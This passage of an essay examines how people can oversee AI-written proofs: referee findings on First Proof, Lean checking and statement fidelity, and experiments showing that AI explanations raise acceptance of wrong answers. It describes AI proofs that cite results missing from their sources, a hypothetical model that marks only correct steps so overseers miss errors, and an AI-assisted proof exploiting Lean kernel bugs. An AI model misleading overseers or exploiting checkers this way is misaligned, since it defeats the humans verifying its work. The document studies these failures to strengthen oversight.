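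The hard parts of a human-written proof tend to leave traces, which Tao calls "natural friction". Examples are an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation, or a paragraph that the author has clearly rewritten several times. Readers can use these traces to see where to slow down. Polishing can remove them along with the typos, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao gives the example of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

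Tao's argument is about learning, and he supports it with experience rather than data. Whether friction also helps people catch errors depends on where the errors are. If authors go wrong mostly where they struggled, signs of that struggle help readers find the mistakes. But authors may check the hard part many times and make a mistake in a step that seemed obvious, which is why Lamport tells them to go one level deeper than seems necessary. The sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn preprints looks like that kind of mistake.

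An experiment could test separately whether notes about difficulty help readers check a proof and whether they help readers learn from it, since they could easily do one without the other. Researchers would take a set of proofs and plant one error in some of them, putting half of the errors at the hardest step and half at a routine step. Some readers would get a text that doesn't show where the difficulty lies, and others would get the same text with a note saying which step is hardest. If the notes help with checking, readers who get them should catch more of the errors at the hardest step, without missing many more elsewhere or rejecting more correct proofs. To test learning, the researchers would instead ask readers a week later to adapt the argument to a new theorem.

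*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark of AI-written research proofs in which expert referees had located 24 errors. Researchers could use it to study where errors fall, without recruiting any readers, by comparing how much explanation the proofs give at those points with how much they give elsewhere.

### What the First Proof referees found

Those proofs come from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions the contributors have not published. The project did not formally grade its first round, in February 2026, and according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. For the second round, the project recruited 30 experts to referee the work of four AI systems on ten problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three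 referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

The referees commented on the exposition but did not grade it. The organisers told them that a comprehensible and correct solution should get at least "minor revisions", even if it was badly written. Of the 39 solutions, the editors judged 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19.

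The comments support Tao's complaint about misplaced detail. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions tended to handle routine parts meticulously and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that don't contain the result. In a problem on weighted sums of random variables, two solutions relied on a pair of lemmas that the cited sources do not appear to contain. One solution's version of one of these lemmas was false, and a slightly weaker form of the other solution's version would imply an open conjecture. A reader who was suspicious of brief passages would have looked in the right place. But a non-expert may not know that a step treated briefly is hard, and the referees warned that a non-expert would have difficulty isolating an error in another solution.

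Good writing was a poor guide to correctness, as some of the comments show.

| Problem | System | Decision | Referees on the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Minor revisions | Best of the four, but lacks citations |
| Lattices | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Essentially flawless | "Not well written" |
| Lattices | UCLA's system | Essentially flawless | Hard to check line by line |
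| Topology | UCLA's system | Minor revisions | Far too long, with a key word undefined |
| Matroids | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Rejected | Lucid, but the crucial step is missing |

An overseer who judged by readability would have preferred the rejected matroid proof to both of the flawless lattice proofs. The evidence is selected comments rather than scores, so it can't show how often this would happen.

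First Proof began scoring exposition in its third round, whose results came out on 14 October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), referees gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. ProofCouncil, a system built by an academic team, passed nine of the ten problems on correctness but received full marks for exposition on only four submissions. An incorrect solution could score below zero on correctness, while a blank or openly partial one scored zero, so a system could lose marks for making referees read a wrong proof.

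### How far back AI-written proofs reach

Li, Zhou and colleagues (*AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, 2026) looked for a measurable difference between proofs by AI systems and by people. They had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry text, and compared the results with Thomas Heath's English translation. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model saw only the statement and the material it could cite, such as definitions and earlier propositions, and it listed everything it used.

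The researchers compared two proofs by dividing the number of sources cited by both by the number cited by at least one. This overlap averaged about 0.68 between two Opus proofs of the same proposition, but only about 0.37 between an Opus proof and Heath's. About 40% of Opus's citations and 13% of Heath's were to foundations, meaning definitions, postulates and "common notions" such as the rule that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

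Opus also cited material from further back in the book. On average, a proposition was 111.2 places from a source it cited for Opus and 86.3 for Heath, with medians of 61 and 38. The measure puts every postulate and common notion at the start of the book, so the last proposition is 464 places from the rule about equal things, even though no reader needs to look that rule up. But Opus's distances were still longer when Li and colleagues counted only citations of one proposition by another.

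They write that readability "is expected to decline" with distance, but they never measured it. The prediction is plausible when a reader has to turn back to a forgotten result, as the split-attention effect implies. But some of the difference arises because the models had to list every source, while Heath's proofs leave many definitions uncited. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same route as Heath's and differed only in how finely they cited. An explicit reference to a definition may give overseers a justification they would otherwise have to supply themselves.

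Whether the models' style helps probably depends on what the reader already knows. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its length when the author can use a shared library of known concepts and theorems. Heath's proof of Proposition 18 of Book V is indirect and uses three earlier theorems, whereas the AI-written proof works directly from the definition of proportion. A reader who knows the three theorems would probably prefer Heath's version, but one who knows only the definition could check the AI-written proof without learning them first.

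Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions changed its overlap with Heath by only 0.047 standard deviations.

### The unit distance proof, rewritten by its readers

In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted one of the best-known conjectures in geometry, and nine mathematicians published a shorter version of its proof. The conjecture concerns a question Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can be scaled to give many such pairs because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a grid point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes each of these distances one unit.

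With the best choice of number, a grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model showed that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, present the argument roughly as follows:

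1. Replace the grid with a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space with f complex coordinates. The lattice comes from a number field, a system of numbers that extends the fractions.
2. Find many lattice elements whose every coordinate has size exactly 1. Adding one of them to a lattice point gives another lattice point, and the two are one unit apart in each coordinate.
3. Keep the lattice points in a bounded region and record only one coordinate of each. A complex number is a point in the plane, so this gives a flat set of points with many unit distances.
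4. Let f grow. For suitable number fields, the unit distances increase fast enough to beat Erdős's bound.

The nine authors state two lemmas at the start, one for passing from the lattice to the plane and one that supplies the elements of size 1. They say these lemmas are the main novelty, and they derive the theorem from them before proving either. A reader therefore learns early which parts are new and what each is for.

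They also simplified the mathematics. The model had used many prime numbers once each, so it had to balance the number of primes against the size of the number field. After reading its proof, Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime would work if it appeared many times, which removes the need for this balancing. The example in the paper uses the prime 101. They call the model's approach "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They also replaced one family of number fields with another that has simpler notation, and cited closely related work that the model's paper had not properly credited.

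Sawin adds an explanation, separate from the proof, of why people had missed the idea. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid fixes one number field and enlarges the region, but this gives the same bound for every field, so there is no sign that changing the field would help. Another author, W. T. Gowers, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. His list for this proof starts with "Look for a counterexample" and later suggests trying number fields of increasing degree. A checker could also use such a list to find the unusual choices.

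Victor Wang, also one of the nine, writes that checking went relatively smoothly because the complete argument fits in a few pages. People might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer argument. His account doesn't compare the two versions, and the original was not obviously hard to check. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check it, soon convinced himself it was correct, and Arul Shankar found it well written. People had already used OpenAI's Codex to improve its exposition. The clearest benefit may be that readers can now change the argument. The paper's example gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Sawin has since reached 0.014114.

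Even the short version assumes a graduate course in algebraic number theory. Gowers, who co-wrote the paper, writes that he lacks the background to assess the disproof in detail. Good exposition reduced the work for specialists but did not make the proof accessible to non-experts.

### Requiring authors to explain

Tao suggests that people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a similar rule for 2027, requiring a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each submission. Its programme committee argues in *Explaining the New Policies* that the rule is needed because AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them.

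STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear on screen and present the work, but allow AI tools to help with the slides. The talk should cover the context, the key ideas, the main technical difficulties and how the authors overcame them. The talk can't correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

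The rule gives reviewers a person's account of where the difficulty lies, but it tests the author's understanding rather than the proof. Someone can explain the plan of a false proof well, and an AI system can coach them. The rule also requires about 700 hours of video, at 25 minutes for each of the 1,665 submissions STOC lists.

### Rules a model could follow

A model can learn to write in the ways that mathematicians recommend, but the danger is that its writing then also determines where the reader looks.

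A proof could open with its plan and its new idea, and link each sentence of the plan to the step that proves it. Without those links, the overview can describe a different argument from the one that follows. For First Proof's computability problem, one referee found that the description of the strategy in ProofCouncil's solution was "at best misleading", although the technical details were correct.

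A model could also quote every result it relies on, say exactly where to find it, and show that its conditions hold. A precise citation can look careful and still be wrong. On First Proof's metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the problem's contributor for essentially the theorem it had to prove, but the paper contains no such statement. An exact reference at least makes a false claim quick to refute, because an overseer only has to open the paper.

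Stating what remains unproved saves the reader from searching for a gap that the model has already identified. First Proof's third-round scoring encourages this, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems. But the whole text has to reflect the admission. One second-round solution opened with a statement that it was partial, then read mostly like a complete proof.

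Marking the least certain step is the most direct substitute for natural friction, and the easiest to get wrong. In the false proof that 12 divides n whenever it divides n², a model could mark the final step, which combines 3 and 4. That step is sound, and a reader who checked it might never question the false claim that 4 divides n. A well-placed mark can also reassure readers too much. In First Proof's problem on random differential equations, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly labelled one property as the "key point", then justified it with a theorem that gives the property almost everywhere rather than everywhere. A reader could assume that a proof that identifies the difficulty also resolves it.

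Suppose a proof has 40 steps, one of them wrong, and an overseer has time to check five and would recognise the error if they checked that step. Five steps chosen at random include the error one time in eight. If the model marks five steps and they include the error 60% of the time, checking those is far better. But a model that has learned to get its proofs accepted might mark only correct steps, and an overseer who checked only those would never find the error.

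An overseer can test the marks on proofs whose errors experts have located, provided the model marked the steps before the experts found the errors. In 20 such proofs, random marks would include the error two or three times, and marks as good as those in the example would include it about 12 times. If the marks never included the error, that would be a warning that they steer readers away from errors, although random marks would also miss all 20 errors about 7% of the time.

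## Machine-checked proofs and the part a person must still read

When Lean has checked a proof, an overseer no longer needs to guess which step is most likely to be wrong, but still has to decide whether the theorem in the Lean file is the one the author claims to have proved.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a theorem's statement and its proof, both written as code. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if every inference follows Lean's rules and the whole proof establishes the statement. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a commentary by the software company noze, points out that it makes no difference whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

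Proofs in Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users share, start from three standard axioms. The first lets a proof treat two statements as equal when each implies the other. The second lets it pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets it treat objects sorted into the same class as equal, as a 12-hour clock does with 1:00 and 13:00.

Authors can add axioms, and in the worst case the added axiom is the theorem itself. They can also write `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept any statement, though with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including placeholders deep in its supporting lemmas. It also shows any use of `native_decide`, which runs a calculation as compiled code and so requires the reader to trust the compiler too.

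Lean's developers recommend a separate tool, *Comparator*, for proofs that may be dishonest. It checks that the submission proves a trusted copy of the statement, and it can run the proof through a second kernel, nanoda, as well as Lean's own.

Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's developers fixed two in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to Lean (2026) it did not affect anyone who used Comparator. The other was more serious, because the release notes from Lean (2026) show that it could be exploited even with Comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about halving even numbers and tripling odd ones. The proof contained no placeholders but exploited this second bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran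 Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shares with Lean. If the two kernels' bugs were unrelated, as Lean's developers report, an honest mistake would hardly ever get past both. A system that searches for anything the checkers will accept is more dangerous, and Kumar's proof shows that such a search can succeed. Overseers can protect themselves by rerunning old proofs on the corrected checker, which takes only computer time.

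If Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accept a proof that uses only the standard axioms, an overseer can regard it as settled that the formal statement follows from those axioms.

### What the checker leaves open

A formal statement has statement fidelity if it means the same thing as the informal claim. Lean has no access to the informal claim, so it gives no warning when the two differ.

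*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all non-negative a and b. Suppose an AI system writes the theorem with the condition that a and b are at least 1. Lean will accept a proof, but the theorem no longer covers a = ½ and b = 2. The system could also err by requiring only that a + b ≥ 0. This version is provable because Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0. For a = 10 and b = −1, it reduces to 0 ≤ 4.5.

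The reader needs to examine only the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on, including those in the library. They can skip the supporting lemmas, even odd-looking ones, because the kernel has checked that the proof uses them validly.

Labels such as "proved" can overstate what a proof establishes. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten linked projects on faster ways to multiply whole numbers. The platform that hosts them marked five as proved, but three established the full claim and two covered only special cases. In a session on one open target, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none made progress toward the target.

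### The August 2026 release

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results with a Lean proof of each. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an unreleased version of its Astra model found all ten using about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated the arguments into Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness.

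In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the twelve separate files that contain only the statements and their definitions at 55.6 KB. That is 379 bytes of proof for every byte a person needs to read. noze examined the same repository and also counted twelve main statements, compared with 249 pages of manuscript. It found no placeholders, added axioms or uses of `native_decide` in the main files.

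Both accounts report that the repository lists its review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert had checked the statements, although they acknowledge that someone may have read them without recording it.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) records that the files specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates both of July's fixes. Nothing suggests that the proofs exploit either bug, but rerunning them on a later version would rule that out.

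### Why a few lines can need a rare expert

The statement of the result about Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem in the theory of operator algebras, is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader. Checking such statements is difficult because the twelve files introduce 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorem statements. The Connes file has 22 of these definitions and the one on spherical codes has 60, while two other results need only 3 each. Readers can rely on library definitions because many people have already examined them, but perhaps no person has read the ones the model wrote for these files.

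Anyone judging the Connes file must know the subject well enough to recognise a subtly wrong definition and must be able to read Lean. In *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, Farmer (2026) roughly estimates that at most 1% of the people who use mathematics in their work use a proof assistant such as Lean, based on fewer than 300,000 users among more than 30 million people. Specialists in any one research field are also few, so very few people are likely to have both skills.

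But two people can share the work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a Lean proof, written entirely by AI agents, of a theorem behind a major result in quantum computing. One of the mathematicians who had published the original theorem joined the project team to audit the statement, and together they followed its definitions down to Lean's most basic terms.

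### Kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi sort mismatches into types, so that an auditor can look for each in turn.

The order of "for every" and "there is" can change a claim completely. Suppose an author claims that there is a limit to how many different prime factors a positive whole number can have. The claim is false, since 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 has four, multiplying it by 11 gives a number with five, and multiplying by another new prime always adds one more. In Lean, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

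```
Claimed:  ∃ C, ∀ n, n has at most C different prime factors
Swapped:  ∀ n, ∃ C, n has at most C different prime factors
```

The claimed version requires a single number C that works for every n, but the swapped version lets C change with n. For example, C can be 4 when n is 210 and 5 when n is 2,310. Lean would accept a one-line proof of the swapped version. An author who described that version as "the number of prime factors is bounded" would have a valid certificate attached to a false claim.

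Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres, proved a weaker theorem than intended. In 2017 Scharf observed that the theorem bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c may depend on the packing. The intended theorem had a single c for all packings. The weaker version still gives Kepler's limit for each packing, because c/r shrinks to zero as r grows.

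Authors sometimes prove a substitute on purpose. Flyspeck's team formalised this bound for finite regions instead of using the usual definition of density as a limit, and openly left the last step to an informal argument. Readers can mistake one version of a problem for another even when the announcement states the difference. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) explain in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without such a force. When they wrote the paper, reviewers had not finished checking that the Lean statement matched the claim.

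A private definition can leave out a condition that nobody thought to mention. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. Euler assumed that a solid has no holes. The result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed about a century to agree on a definition that excludes such cases.

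The domain can also be too narrow, as with the inequality that covered only numbers from 1 upwards. In Lean, this problem can be harder to see because Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes, and a definition may cover only one level. The Connes file defines one of its conditions using only spaces in the same universe as the group. The restriction looks harmless for the countable groups in the conjecture, but a reader needs specialist knowledge to see that any violation on a very large space also appears on a smaller one in the lowest universe.

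The meaning of a claim about computation depends on how the author encodes computers. The closest vector problem asks for the point of a lattice nearest to a given point. The file on this problem has its own definitions of Turing machines and of NP, the standard class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If one of those definitions were wrong, the proof would still be valid, but "hard" would not have its usual meaning.

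### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called a von Neumann algebra, from any group, and different groups often give the same algebra. According to Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Alain Connes conjectured that this can't happen for countable groups that meet two conditions. The first, Kazhdan's property (T), restricts how a group can act on certain spaces. The second, the ICC condition, requires the group to be infinite and every element g except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates (elements of the form hgh⁻¹).

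OpenAI's proof constructs infinitely many different groups that meet both conditions and share one algebra. As *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) describes it, the proof combines a fixed group H with a commutative group D that H acts on. The algebra depends on how H moves the points of a probability space built from D, but not on the rule for adding those points. OpenAI changes that rule, much like switching between binary addition with and without carrying. With two binary digits, 01 + 01 is 10 with carrying and 00 without. In one version of D, any element added to itself gives zero, while in another, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together. H contributes no such elements, so the combined groups differ even though their algebras match.

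Kallel and El Louadi report that within a day of the release, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups fail the ICC condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The commentators also questioned where the critique came from, because its text looked machine-generated and the institution behind it seemed to exist only as a website. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no qualified specialist who had read the 223 lines and publicly given a verdict.

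They treat the dispute as another type of mismatch, in which a proof shows that an object meets a formal condition but doubt remains about how the object relates to the intended one. This seems wrong. By their own account, the Lean statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way, so the kernel has checked that OpenAI's lemmas establish the condition for these particular groups. A counterexample also only has to exist, so it doesn't need to resemble anything anyone had in mind. To succeed, a critic would have to find a fault in one of the definitions or in the kernel.

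The conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof is wrong. By 27 July, Zhou had drafted a separate counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It keeps D the same and changes only the action of H. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another. A different counterexample is better evidence about the conjecture than another opinion on OpenAI's would be, though Kallel and El Louadi mention the rival counterexamples as part of the confusion.

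OpenAI's stronger claim, that infinitely many such groups share an algebra, still had no independent proof when Sienicki and Sienicki wrote in September. Weisstein notes that the claim also answers Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra, but that answer depends on OpenAI's proof alone.

### What the human audit examined

Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results, at least one for each. No confirmed error in a main result has survived. Some of the assessments were only partial checks, though, and three of the results, including the one on Connes's conjecture, had only one assessment each. For the sphere-packing result, one reviewer recalculated the central constant, about 0.604, but did not rederive every estimate behind it. Two reviewers of a result on the volume of convex bodies disagreed about how much revision it needed,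 and one of them found the analysis too compressed to check.

The reviewers mistakenly reported an error in a formula in the quantum result. The formula concerned the probability of failure, marked by a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The reviewers therefore read it as the probability of success, and their objection was correct for that altered formula. They withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

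Much of this work went into checking the written proofs, which, for establishing that the theorems are true, repeated what the kernel had already done. If the Lean statement about convex bodies is faithful, the theorem holds however compressed the manuscript is. Some reviewers compared Lean statements with the manuscript, but the audit's coverage table records no check of the private definitions for any result. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the audit is not independent, since they organised the project, wrote some of the reviews and had AI help with the article.

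Later research sometimes tests a statement better than a review does. After the release, Song proved a stronger hardness result for the closest vector problem. If Song's definitions match the usual ones, OpenAI's conclusion no longer depends on its own definition of NP.

### Whether an unread proof is worth having

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because people have read it, doubted it, simplified it, taught it and used it. They said formal proofs about programs were too long and tedious for anyone to read, so people could not come to trust them this way. In 1988 James Fetzer objected that a formal proof relates formal objects to one another and can't show that any of them matches something outside the system, such as a physical machine.

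Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's point to mathematics. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if someone first writes the question formally, and that formal version might not match the question either. At some point a person has to judge whether a formal sentence means what people meant. The argument is sound, but the judgement could still be easy to make and possible to test.

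In their 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton use the 1979 argument against OpenAI's October release. They ask who checks the definitions, who checks the checker, and what use a proof is if nobody can read it. The question about definitions is the strongest, for the reasons above. They go too far on the others. They write that accepting a certificate means trusting the model's hidden reasoning, but the kernel's purpose is to make that trust unnecessary. They also predict that formal provers will never finish checking the truly interesting theorems, but *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

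DeMillo and Lipton complain that a machine-checked proof conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. That makes it much less useful to a mathematician who wants ideas to reuse. But an overseer who only has to accept or reject a claim may need little more, provided they know what the claim is.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede defend intelligible proofs for a related reason, which is that someone who follows such a proof has grounds for belief that don't depend on anyone's word and can pass those grounds on. Lean preserves some of this independence, since anyone can rerun the check. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Friedman describes Lean as a mechanised sceptic, like a colleague who refuses to believe a claim until forced to. But a reader who reruns the check learns only that the theorem holds, not why.

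*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* accepts that mathematicians decide socially what to believe, but holds that the debate has moved from the proof to the formal statement. The certificate then leaves less to read, as noze also notes. Kallel and El Louadi reply that the reading is shorter but takes no less expertise. They add that people who read a proof line by line used to check its statement along the way, because they couldn't follow the proof without understanding its objects. Lean removes the need for that line-by-line reading. Both points seem right, so someone has to read the statement as a separate task.

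### Designs that make statements easier to check

Putting the statements in their own files, as OpenAI did, shows the reader where to look. Having someone other than the prover write them is safer still. In Lean's public benchmark, problem authors write each trusted statement once, and Comparator accepts only submissions that prove it.

According to Lean, contributors to the same benchmark can submit only problems they can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of extra setup. Kallel and El Louadi recommend library definitions for the same reason. Their advice helps only where the library has the right definition, and they don't report how many of OpenAI's 218 definitions had an equivalent in the library.

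When a formal statement must differ from the text, the author can list the differences. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper written largely by AI agents, comes with a guide that links each numbered statement to its Lean version and lists differences, such as an explicit constant where the text gives only a rate of growth. The human author checked the main definitions and statements.

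Test cases let specialists who don't read Lean check a private definition. For the ICC condition, a specialist could ask for one group that must fail and one that must pass. The whole numbers under addition must fail, because in a commutative group each element's only conjugate is itself. The free group on two generators, which consists of all strings of two symbols and their inverses with no rule except cancellation, must pass. Lean can then check proofs that the definition gives both results. A picture frame would be a similar test for a definition of a solid. A definition can pass every test and still be wrong, but one that accidentally admits everything or nothing will fail quickly.

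An overseer can also ask a second person or model to write the formal statement from the informal claim alone, and require the prover to prove both versions. Proving both establishes the claim if either version is faithful. In the example about prime factors, a second writer who got the order right would produce a statement that nobody can prove, because it is false. This works less well when both writers are copies of one model, because they may misread the claim in the same way.

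AI systems can also compare Lean statements with the claims they are meant to express, but they make mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test called LeanTrail. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that a claim had a faithful Lean version, it was wrong 17.9% of the time because the statement was too weak. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that had a faithful version. An overseer could use a model as strict as GPT-6 Sol to approve the easy cases and send the rest to a person.

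Kallel and El Louadi want journals to name and credit that person's role. They would also label each result by how far the checking went, from a proof checked only by the kernel to one with a published argument that the formal and informal statements agree.

### Arguments with no formal version

Formal checking is also used in a few areas outside mathematics. It can confirm that a program meets its specification, for example, but someone still has to judge whether the specification describes what the users need. Most arguments that overseers face have no formal version, because they depend on facts about the world. Suppose an AI system argues that a plant's cooling will almost never fail, because it has two pumps and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. Lean could confirm that the chance of both failing is 1 in a million if the failures are independent, but not that they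 are independent or that the 1 in 1,000 figure is correct. If one power cut can stop both pumps, the real risk may be far higher, even though the proof is still valid.

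## Why a clear explanation can make people accept wrong answers

An overseer judging the argument about the two cooling pumps can't check it with Lean, and may have only the AI system's explanation to go on. A useful explanation would say where each pump gets its power, so that the overseer could notice a shared supply. If it instead dwelt on how reliable the pumps are, it might persuade the overseer without helping them check the argument. In experiments on AI advice, explanations have often been persuasive in this way, and people who read them accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

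### Explanations that raise acceptance of every answer

In many early experiments, explanations appeared to help because the AI system was much better at the task than people were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the help of an AI system, which was 87% accurate by itself. Anything that made these people agree with the system more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood its reasons.

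Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI system was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People who saw the system's answers did better than people alone or the system alone. But explaining the answers did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only how confident the system was. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, so the net change was small.

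*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), a fact-checking experiment, showed the harm more plainly. On claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly, people who read its explanation judged correctly 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people who read retrieved passages instead. Readers spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so the wrong ones don't seem to have made them suspicious.

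In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested coloured highlights that link facts in an AI-written solution to the places in the question they came from. Sixty-three students each judged ten solutions to arithmetic and reading problems, with up to two minutes for each solution. Half the solutions in the pool were wrong. One group saw solutions with highlights, and the other saw the same kind of solutions without them.

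| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Right solutions rejected | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Average time | 62 s | 47 s |

The highlights made students faster and more likely to accept answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the published spreads describe differences between students, the fall in false alarms could easily be due to chance, but the fall in detection is harder to explain that way.

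The bathroom-floor problem suggests why this might happen. Highlights would show that the 10 tiles, the 20 tiles and the 6 inches all come from the question. The mistake is in dividing by 12, which isn't in the question and so wouldn't be highlighted. The reader would see three facts confirmed and nothing marked as doubtful.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are right much more than half the time. Their figures imply that this holds once a model is right more than about 75% of the time. If 90 of every 100 solutions are right, highlights would raise the share of correct verdicts from 78% to 82%, but they would also raise the share of accepted solutions that are wrong from 3.8% to 5.6%. This would be worse for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong solutions.

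### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Deferring to a model can produce scores that look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives about 55% correct. A model gets 70% right, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, they score 82%. This beats both the model's score and their own unaided score, even though they haven't checked any of the model's arguments. The advantage over the model disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

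Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this happened in an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. People who talked with a language model had outscored both the model and unaided people, and Bowman's team partly credited tactics such as cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations, all about factual exam questions. People who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. People who sent no messages did best. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

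The pattern fits deference, but it would also appear if people talked longer about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often even if talking helped. Bowman's participants also beat the model on questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. The number of messages made no detectable difference on those questions, and people could seldom have known the answers beforehand, so deference probably isn't the whole explanation.

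In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer unaided. Each of the 192 participants got four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for their first guess and then questioned GPT-3.5, a model from 2023 that had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read arguments a model had written for both answers.

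| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
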